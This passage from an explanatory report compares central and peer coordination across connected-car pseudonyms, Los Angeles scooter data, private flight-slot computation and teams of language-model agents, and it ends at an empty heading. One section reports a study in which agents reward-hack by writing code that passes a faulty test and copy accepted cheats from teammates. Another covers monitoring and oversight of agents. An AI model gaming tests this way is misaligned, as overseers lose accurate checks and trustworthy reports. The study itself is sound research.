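1. The car asks a registration authority for certificates, through a relay that conceals where the request came from. This authority knows the car's long-term identity and checks that it is entitled to them.
2. The registration authority turns the request into many single ones, shuffles them with other cars' requests and passes them to a second body, the pseudonym authority.
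3. The pseudonym authority signs each certificate without knowing which car it is for, and encrypts it so that only that car can read it.
4. The registration authority delivers the encrypted certificates to the car.

The registration authority knows a car's identity but cannot read its pseudonyms. The pseudonym authority has the pseudonyms but cannot tell which car they belong to, or even which ones belong to the same car. The two would have to combine their records to track a car.

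The scheme deliberately allows a car's pseudonyms to be linked when the car sends false or dangerous messages and has to lose its certificates. Two further bodies each hold half of the information needed to link them, and a misbehaviour authority can ask for both halves. A car's privacy therefore depends on these bodies refusing to cooperate without good cause. According to *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017), the usual ways of excluding a car violate its privacy, because somebody has to trace the pseudonym back to the vehicle.

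Pseudonyms also let a car with 20 valid certificates pretend to be 20 cars, as *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) warns. In the junction protocol, such a car could claim slot after slot under different names and keep the other cars waiting. One proposed scheme prevents this by making only one pseudonym valid at a time.

An outsider with radio receivers can link a car's pseudonyms without the authorities' records. Connected cars send up to ten messages a second, and at that rate a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between messages. If messages under one pseudonym stop and messages under another start 1.5 metres further along the same lane, both pseudonyms almost certainly belong to the same car.

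Experiments confirm that this works. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) collects several:

| Researchers | What the eavesdropper could hear | Success in tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedersheim and colleagues | All the traffic | Almost 100% |
| Buttyán and colleagues | Half of the junctions | 90% |
| Petit and colleagues | Two receiving stations | 40% |
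| Petit and colleagues | Eight receiving stations | 90% |

Petit and colleagues tested the attack with radio equipment on real roads, so their result is the best evidence that it is practical. However, their eight stations covered only a small area, and a whole city would need many more. Aircraft are easier to track because one receiver can pick up their signals across hundreds of kilometres. In a city, whoever already had a radio at every junction, such as the operator of the junction managers, would be best placed to track cars. Installing central equipment among cars that broadcast would give one body an almost complete view of their movements, even if the managers themselves requested very little information.

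A car could stop an eavesdropper from following it by staying silent for a while when it changes pseudonym. But if it stays silent for five seconds at 15 metres per second, it travels 75 metres without broadcasting its position, and the cars that need to avoid it lose track of it too. Cars could instead all change pseudonyms at the same time, like the aircraft that change on the same date, but this works only where there is enough traffic to mix with. With either method, a camera could still identify a car by its number plate.

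### Los Angeles and the scooter trips

In Los Angeles, the data went to a central authority, the city's transport department. Rental companies had placed thousands of electric scooters on the streets in what the appeals court called a "near-overnight invasion", and the scooters cluttered pavements and blocked access. To get permits, companies had to share data with the department through software called the Mobility Data Specification. Judge Hurwitz wrote in his opinion in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* that they had to disclose the real-time location of every scooter. The lower court noted in its *Order Granting MTD* (2021) that the data also included the routes of trips, accurate to a few dozen feet, but not the riders' names.

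The department said it needed the data to "actively manage private mobility providers and the public right-of-way". Two riders, backed by the American Civil Liberties Union, sued in 2020. They argued that collecting everybody's trip data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution and broke a California law on electronic privacy.

The dispute was partly about whether the data were anonymous. The ACLU of Northern California's summary of the case gives the example of a trip from a home to a therapist's office. The home address suggests who the rider is, and the destination reveals something private about them. Seven privacy and urban planning experts told the appeals court that the lower court had been wrong to treat the data as anonymous (Albert, 2021, *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*).

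Research on other location data supports the experts. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location only to the nearest antenna and hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of them. The result does not carry over directly to scooters, because each phone record followed one person for months, while a scooter has a new rider on nearly every trip. But somebody who saw a neighbour ride off at 8:10 could still look up the only trip that began there at that time and learn where it ended.

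The appeals court ruled for the city in May 2022. It applied the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. Riders had given their location to the scooter company, so the city's collection of it was not a search. The court also held that the California law did not allow individuals to bring this kind of claim. The ruling leaves open whether police would need a warrant to demand records of a particular customer's past trips, according to ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022).

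The ruling settled whether the city was allowed to collect the data, but not whether it needed so much. To deal with scooters on the pavement, a city needs to know where they are parked. To plan cycle lanes, it needs to know how many trips use each street, which a company could count and report without handing over records of individual trips. The best argument for detailed data is that the city can use it to check that a company reports honestly, but a sample might be enough.

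| Design | Who receives the state | Who can keep it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | Anyone with a receiver, up to 600 km away | Everyone who receives it | No common limit |
| Claims between cars | Anyone within about 200 m | Everyone who receives it | The protocol sets no limit |
| Junction manager | The manager | The manager | It needs the data only until the car has crossed |
| Los Angeles scooters | The rental company and the city | The company and the city | The city follows its own retention policies |

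The central designs send location data to fewer recipients, and a court or parliament can order those recipients to delete it. Nobody can give such an order to every owner of an ADS-B receiver. But the recipient in Los Angeles is a public authority that sees every trip in the city and can share that data with the police. The central design is therefore better for people who mainly fear strangers, but it is better for those who mainly fear the authorities only if the law limits what the authorities may collect and keep.

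### Swapping flight slots without showing the costs

A coordinator can sometimes find the best plan without seeing the private data it depends on. The European research project SlotMachine tried this for flight delays. When bad weather reduces the capacity of an airport or a piece of airspace, each flight gets a slot, usually in the order of the original schedule. A half-hour delay may cost very little on one flight but cause dozens of missed connections on another, so airlines could gain by swapping slots. Finding the best swaps requires comparing what each delay would cost, but airlines do not want competitors to learn those figures.

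Multi-party computation solves this problem. *SPAM* (2023), a paper on private aircraft management, defines it as a way for several parties to calculate a result from their combined data while revealing only the result. One method is to split each number into random parts. Suppose airline A would lose €1,000 by taking a later slot, and airline B would gain €6,000 by taking A's earlier one. Each airline splits its figure into three parts and sends one part to each of three servers run by different organisations.

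| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 4,200 | −7,900 | 2,700 | −1,000 |
| Airline B | −1,300 | 5,500 | 1,800 | 6,000 |
| Total | 2,900 | −2,400 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

Each server adds the two parts it has received, and the three totals add up to €5,000, the saving from the swap. No server receives either airline's figure. In a real system, the parts come from a range of numbers that wraps around like a clock face, so a single part reveals nothing. The airlines' figures stay private as long as the servers do not pool their parts, and the privacy of the cars' pseudonyms depends on the same assumption.

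The result can still reveal private information. If the servers published the €5,000, airline A could add its own €1,000 and work out B's figure exactly. They should therefore publish only whether the swap is worthwhile, though A would still learn that B gains more than €1,000.

Hiding the figures makes the calculation slower. A server can add its parts without contacting the others, but the servers have to exchange messages to find out which of two hidden numbers is larger. The standard method of assigning 100 flights to 100 slots takes on the order of 100³, or a million, steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in a moment. If each step had to wait one millisecond for a message, they would take about 17 minutes, although servers can shorten this by handling many steps at once. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (Lorünser, Wohner and Krenn, 2022) reports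 algorithms that ran about 50 times faster under encryption than the previous approach. Its solver can also attach a proof that the servers calculated correctly, but this takes more time.

SlotMachine's other approach gives up some quality to save time. In *A Distributed Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms and Multi-party Computation* (2022), Schuetz, Lorünser and colleagues leave the search for a good plan outside the encryption. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best plans so far, generates possible orders for the flights, and the servers only score them. Scoring is fast because each order is public, so for 100 flights each server adds up 100 of its parts, and the servers exchange messages only to compare the totals.

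A genetic algorithm may find a good plan but miss the best one, even though encryption does not make any score less accurate. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to order 50 flights, and a search that tries 100 plans in each of 1,000 rounds examines only 100,000 of them. The search also has less information to work with if, to protect privacy, the servers reveal only which plans rank highest and not by how much. An exact solver finds the best plan but has to do far more of its work under encryption.

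Hidden figures are also easy to falsify. An airline could exaggerate the cost of every delay to get better slots, and nobody could check. One remedy is to give each airline a fixed number of points to divide among its flights, so giving more to one flight leaves fewer for the others.

The method suits slot swapping because airlines need to hide only their costs and have minutes or hours to reach an agreement. It would be much less useful for two aircraft about to collide, which have only seconds and need to know each other's positions.

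## Teams of language-model agents: central and peer coordination tested

Language-model agents in a team depend on each other's work, while vehicles only have to keep out of each other's way. The agents send each other instructions, findings and finished code. An orchestrator has to understand what each agent has found, but an air traffic controller can direct an aircraft knowing little more than its position, speed and route. The orchestrator is usually a language model too, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents it directs.

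### Five ways to organise a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared central and peer teams on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested five designs with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), for a total of 260 combinations.

| Design | Who may message whom | Who produces the answer |
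|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent |
| Independent | Three agents each report to an aggregator, but not to each other | The aggregator, which joins the reports without comparing them |
| Central | An orchestrator exchanges messages with three workers, who cannot message each other | The orchestrator, after up to five rounds of assigning and checking work |
| Peer | Each of three agents messages the other two | The three agents together, after three rounds of debate |
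| Hybrid | As in the central design, plus limited messages between workers | The orchestrator |

The next table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much central and peer teams changed that rate.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with a central team | Change with a peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
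| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.5% |

These changes are relative. With an orchestrator, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% on the finance tasks and fell from 56.8% to 28.2% on the planning tasks.

The kind of task mattered far more than the choice between an orchestrator and peers. Both kinds of team did very well on finance and very badly on planning. Averaged over all the benchmarks, peer teams solved 47.7% of the tasks, single agents 46.6% and central teams 46.3%.

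Finance tasks suit a team because they divide into independent parts. In one example, one worker covered regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through such sources one after another and examined none of them in depth.

In the planning tasks, which come from the video game Minecraft, an agent has to craft an item from the materials it holds. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A central team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Assigning the first two jobs to separate workers was pointless, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages about those jobs used effort the team needed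 for the task. Carlini's sixteen agents had a similar problem with the Linux kernel, where extra agents did not help until he found a way to divide the work.

Hybrid teams solved 45.2% of the tasks and did not stand out here, although a hybrid was the safest design over Vienna. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, 3.2% in peer teams and 1.8% in central ones. Teams of independent agents did worst, solving 37.0% of the tasks.

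### The cost of coordination

A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Central teams needed 27.7 turns (285% more) and peer teams needed 26.1 (263% more). Both kinds of team sent about 0.4 messages per turn, or around 11 per task.

The two designs had about the same overhead partly because the teams were so small. Three peers form three pairs, and an orchestrator with three workers also has three links. As teams grow, the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of links to an orchestrator, so peer debate should add relatively more overhead. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

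The computing budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces) across designs, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that central and peer teams achieved about a third as many successes per token as single agents. Since the average success rates were nearly equal, this implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which still gained almost nothing overall.

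*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. One agent can use everything it has read, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages. A summary can't contain more information about the question than the text it came from, and it usually contains less. In tests with three model families on questions that require several linked steps, single agents matched or beat teams with the same budget of reasoning tokens. The argument is strongest when all the material fits into one agent's working memory. It is weaker for finance tasks like those Kim and colleagues used, where a single agent ran out of steps before it had read enough.

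### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, peer teams 7.8 times and central teams 4.4 times. These figures, the most quoted from their paper, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced along the way. They do not count wrong answers, so they are weaker evidence for an orchestrator than they seem.

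Wrong answers cannot have multiplied that much, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of the tasks, 1.18 times as many as a single agent, and the failure rates of central and peer teams were within about 2% of a single agent's.

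A plausible explanation for the larger figures is that an orchestrator or a debating peer can catch a mistake that an aggregator would pass on. Central teams contradicted themselves less often than single agents and left out fewer facts they had already established. However, once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the designs, the estimated amplification did not by itself predict how well a team would do.

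### How well the results predict

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict a team's success from its model, task and design. It explains about 37% of the variation in results they held back for testing (R² = 0.373). An equation that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little.

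Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper with 180 combinations, that the equation identifies the best design for 87% of unseen tasks. The later version claims this only for 87% of held-out combinations from the same benchmarks. The equation is much less reliable for a kind of task it was not fitted to.

The most robust finding is that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on the software repair and command-line benchmarks. It has exceptions, such as the peer teams that improved on a single agent's 62.9% in office work. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule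 rather than a universal scaling principle".

Chance may also explain part of the pattern. On those two benchmarks, each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. A model that scored unusually low by chance when working alone would probably score higher on a second attempt, with or without a team, and one that scored unusually high by chance would probably score lower.

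### Newer models

Most of the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Kim and colleagues repeated the web-browsing test with three models from late 2025.

| Model | Single agent | Central team | Peer team | Hybrid team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
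| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 36% |

Central and peer teams both beat a single agent with every model, but neither was consistently better than the other. The hybrid was not the best for any of the three models, although the equation had predicted it would be best for all of them.

An orchestrator can still make sense for reasons other than success rates. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a follow-up on agents that talk to customers, tests only the central design because it gives the customer one agent to talk to. Independent agents would each hold a separate conversation with the customer.

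### What peers tell each other

Peer teams depend on their members sharing the right information, and current models are often bad at this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. Diyi Yang, the computer scientist who led the research, thinks the bottleneck is their social intelligence, not their coding skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents were told to help each other and lost nothing by doing so. Even so, the more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

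Better rules for messages can help agents coordinate. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order goods from the next. Each knows only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, so a small change in customer demand can grow into large swings further up the chain. In the experiment, customer demand doubled in the fourth round.

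When the agents exchanged their orders and the reasons for them, the swings lasted more than ten rounds and the total cost was $7,300. In the other version, each agent also told its neighbours how its order would change under different conditions, for example if demand rose by another 10%. Orders then settled within three or four rounds, and the cost fell by 41.8% to $4,251. The test used a small model from 2024, ran only three to five trials per setting, and included no orchestrator for comparison. But the result suggests that some of the weakness of peer teams comes from the content of their messages, which designers can change without adding a central coordinator.

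### One faulty worker

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing team systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made mistakes the other agents would find hard to notice. In others they inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents were not told about the fault.

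Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams (where all agents talk to each other) and 23.7% in chains (where each agent passes its work to the next). The average drop was largest in coding, at 22.6%, because one wrong line can break a whole program. In translation, it was 4.7%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of the answer from different agents and can reject a bad one. In a chain, each agent receives only one version. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent trusts the forecast and orders materials for 105,000.

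Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about central control in general. The faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a worker, never the judge or critic at the top, so the tests did not measure the effect of a fault at the top, which is the most serious risk for central designs. The teams also differed in size. The hierarchies had three or four agents, but one of the two flat systems had only two, so a single faulty agent made up half of that team.

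Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies. They instructed every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages between agents. Together, the remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems, a chain and a flat team. Better checking can therefore give a flat team much of the protection that a hierarchy provides.

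### When messages fail

A later experiment produced the opposite ranking when it disrupted messages between healthy agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks while messages went missing or arrived late, incomplete or corrupted. Flat teams completed 53.0% of the tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

Almost all of this difference arose when a worker handed its evidence to the agent that checked it or made the decision. If that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others, because the evidence could reach the deciding agent by another path. If the fault affected an earlier message, such as a request for action, the designs differed by less than one point. Switching to a flat team rescued between 19% and 27% of the runs that had failed in other designs, while switching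 to a better language model rescued less than 5%.

The two experiments are consistent if redundancy, rather than rank, explains their results. The hierarchies in the first had several workers on the same problem, so the top agent could compare their answers. The flat teams in the second could pass the same evidence along several routes. A central team with one worker on each part of the task and one route for each message has neither protection.

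Zhou and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning. When part of a message was missing, the share rose to 76.2%, because the rest still read like a normal message. Trains on the Cambrian line had the same problem when they received movement authorities that were missing their speed restrictions. In both cases, a second source helped only if the same fault had not affected it.

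### When the orchestrator is wrong

An orchestrator can fail by dividing the task badly, choosing the wrong worker or losing track of the goal. Reid and colleagues point out that such a failure affects every worker downstream, because workers generally do not see the whole task.

Suppose somebody asks a team to compare the 2025 profits of ten companies, and the orchestrator writes "2024" in all ten assignments. Each worker finds the correct figure for the wrong year. The results don't look odd because they match each other and the orchestrator's plan. If only one worker had made this mistake, its figure might have stood out. A peer who had read the original request could have noticed the error, but the orchestrator never sent the workers that request.

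When an orchestrator and its workers each make mistakes equally often, the orchestrator's mistakes affect fewer jobs than the workers' do, but each one spoils the whole job. If ten workers each get their part wrong 5% of the time, independently, all ten parts are right in only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of jobs. If the workers are perfect but the orchestrator misdirects all of them 5% of the time, 95% of jobs are entirely right. Comparing the workers' results cannot reveal the orchestrator's mistakes, so someone other than the orchestrator should check the assignments against the original request.

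In the web-browsing test, Kim and colleagues compared teams that had a strong orchestrator and weak workers with teams that had a weak orchestrator and strong workers. With models from each of the three companies, the teams with strong workers did slightly better, by two to five percentage points, but with 100 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. For the OpenAI and Google models, both kinds of mixed team did much worse than a team made up only of the strong model, by 13 to 19 points.

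Finding the source of a failure is hard in any of these designs. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that an error can pass through so many rounds of messages that its original cause is no longer visible. A central team at least brings all assignments and results together in one place, but a record of them is useful only if someone other than the orchestrator can read it.

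### Cheating that spreads

The faults in all these experiments were mistakes or lost messages. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid studied what happens when one agent breaks a rule and the others can see that it worked. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each design in advance.

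Every agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

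In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. The table gives results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
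| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |

In the first round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated even though the shared record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents without it.

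Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and changing only the label on the same cheat changed how many copied it. The record also gave agents a working method when every honest solution had failed, which would explain why many copied cheats even after a rejection. The two explanations need different remedies, because correcting a label removes the permission but leaves the method visible.

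To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

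The habit of cheating carried over to a second problem mainly when the same conversation continued. Vaid gave agents the second problem with an empty shared record. In continued conversations, 70% of agents shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, where no cheat had been labelled accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

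Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use, but much better evidence that agents that rarely cheat alone can cheat routinely in a team.

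### When peers are the only check

Peer review is valuable if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose five agents vote on a piece of work, and each would approve a cheat as often as it would commit one. A majority would approve the cheat about 0.3% of the time at the 7% rate for agents working alone, but 99.8% of the time at the 94% rate for agents that have seen an accepted cheat. The shared record leads the reviewers to make the same mistake, so a team whose only check is peer review can lose that check when cheating spreads.

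Honest peers can still help if they act early. When the cheat had no label, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, most agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings worked when posted in the team's chat, but not when left as notes beside the code in the record.

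In most of Vaid's experiments a central check caused the trouble, so the results do not simply support having a central checker. The automatic test wrongly accepted a cheat, and every agent that read the record saw that verdict, much as an orchestrator's mistake reaches every worker. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

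The central AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The reviewer could see and label work but could not remove it from the record, so it could refuse permission for a method but could not keep the method from other agents. Vaid leaves to future research whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread. Removing them would also require someone with authority over a record that every agent uses, which is easy to arrange when all the agents have one owner.

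## Proposals for overseeing AI agents that belong to different owners

When agents belong to different people and companies, nobody has authority over all of them by default. Suppose a traveller's assistant books a room through a hotel's agent, which takes payment through a bank's agent. None of the three owners can read the other two agents' instructions, correct their records or switch them off.

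*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, sorts fleets by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may accept common rules, as drone traffic service providers do. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no authority covers them all. The further a fleet is from single ownership, the fewer controls an organisation deploying an agent can apply on its own.

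Researchers have proposed several ways to regain some oversight. The table's last column is partly inference, because most of these designs exist only on paper or in simulation.

| Proposal | What the overseer sees | What it can command | Who would run it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, logs and incident reports | Which agent acted, for whom, and part of what it did | Nothing directly, but services can refuse an agent | AI companies, online services and registries | Agents keep working but are harder to trace |
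| Supervised market | Owners, transactions and use of resources | Entry, fees, deposits and a halt to trading | A market operator and independent overseers | Trading stops, or goes on without protection |
| Ripple Effect Protocol | There is no overseer; agents see their neighbours' signals | Nothing | The agents | Neighbours lose a signal or act on a false one |
| Negotiation with a tax-like overseer | The cost of each option and the credits spent | How agents draw up options, but not which one they choose | A public authority | Agents can still bargain, probably with worse results |

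### Identifiers, logs and incident reports

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that even well-trained AI agents need external systems to be safe. The basic one is an agent identifier, a unique code for each running copy of an agent, since copies of the same model can have different users, tools and histories. The identifier can link to certificates, for example about which tools the agent may use, and to the person or company responsible for the agent. An intermediary could keep their identity private and release it for legal action, as internet providers do with their customers' details.

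*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) illustrates the use of identifiers with the example of an agent that works across many services, malfunctions and floods them with requests. Each service can revoke the agent's access, but the agent can still move on to services it has not yet used. If all the services record the same identifier for the agent, a report from one can warn the rest.

Identifiers show who acted but not what they did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper that Chan also led, proposes two ways to find out. Real-time monitoring checks each action against clear rules, such as a spending limit, and doesn't have to store anything. Activity logs let investigators trace harm that appears only later or that several agents caused together. The company that serves an agent can log all its inputs and outputs, while a bank or booking site can log only its own dealings with the agent.

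Even with complete logs, the company running one agent cannot observe how that agent's messages affect another company's agent. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest letting agents, as well as people, report incidents. Such reports could also cover agents on private machines, which no company monitors. But agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers, so somebody has to filter the reports.

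The services that agents use can enforce rules, even though none of these proposals gives an overseer direct command of the agents. A bank could refuse any agent without an identifier. A website could give agents a separate channel and close it during an emergency while people continue to use the site. A payment service could reverse an agent's mistaken purchase, though nobody can reverse a leak of private data. Easy reversals may also make owners less careful.

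How far a certificate can be trusted depends on the body that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. A flawed standard can also be hard to replace once everybody depends on it. The protocol that directs traffic between internet networks lets any network announce a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally brought it down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks such announcements.

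### Markets with a supervisor

A stronger proposal is to supervise the markets where agents trade. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can follow. They propose "sandbox economies", digital markets with controlled links to the human economy, so that a collapse like the automated stock market crash of 2010 would be less likely to spread. Each user might receive the same amount of a special currency, so that owners could not outbid one another just by having more money, though a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully.

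The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, described the supervision in more detail in a second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In it, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues worry that a network of agents could acquire abilities that none of its members has, which tests of single agents would miss. To enter their proposed market, an agent would need an identity in a central directory, tied to its legal owner. The market would record every transaction in a ledger designed to reveal tampering, and would control agents through fees, deposits and halts.

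A small fee on each interaction would discourage floods of requests. In Anthropic's job-queue test, agents sent 2.4 million requests in one run. A fee of a tenth of a cent per request would have cost them $2,400, while an agent that sent 100 requests would have paid ten cents.

An agent would also put down a deposit before a risky task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain €100 by cheating and keeps the money even if caught. If the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed €500 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it catches half, the deposit must exceed €200. The less often the overseer catches cheating, the larger the deposit must be, and owners with little money may be unable to pay it.

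If the number of transactions or an agent's use of resources rose too fast, the market could raise fees, slow particular agents down or pause all non-essential activity. Paused activity would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A pause does little harm to an agent comparing hotel prices, but an agent halfway through a linked series of payments needs a safe point at which to stop.

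People could not review everything at this speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three layers of oversight. Automated overseers would flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer would freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. Suppose agents make 10 million transactions a day, the overseers flag one in 1,000, and the second layer settles 99% of those. That leaves 100 cases a day for people. If an event makes many agents behave oddly at once and flags rise tenfold, people get 1,000 cases a day, and a queue forms like the one that held up Waymo's cars.

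Safety checks also use computing time, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that skip them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but acknowledge that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. Many of their measures still need development.

### Agreement without an overseer

The Ripple Effect Protocol needs no such operator. Chopra and colleagues designed it for agents from different organisations. Existing message standards let these agents communicate but do not help them agree. Under the protocol, each agent uses a formula or a language model to combine its neighbours' signals about how their decisions would change. It then adjusts a few values that guide its own next decision, such as its target stock in the supply-chain game.

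When the whole group must settle on one value, the protocol can take the median of the proposals, so that a single extreme proposal has little effect. If five agents propose prices of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100, the median is 12, while the average is 29.2. But an owner who controls three of the five agents can set the result, so in an open network the median protects the group only if somebody checks who owns the agents. That check may require a central register, even if the protocol has no central overseer.

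Chopra and colleagues report improvements of 41% to 100% over ordinary messaging in three tests. In one, a supply-chain game, the agents had a common interest in low costs and no reason to mislead each other. In another, a fishing game, they competed for a limited stock. All the agents ran on the same model, so the tests provide little evidence about a mixture of agents from different developers.

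The signals can also be commercially sensitive. A shop that tells its supplier how much more it would order in a shortage weakens its own bargaining position. Encrypted computation like that developed for airline slots might hide some of this information.

### Bargaining with a tax-like overseer

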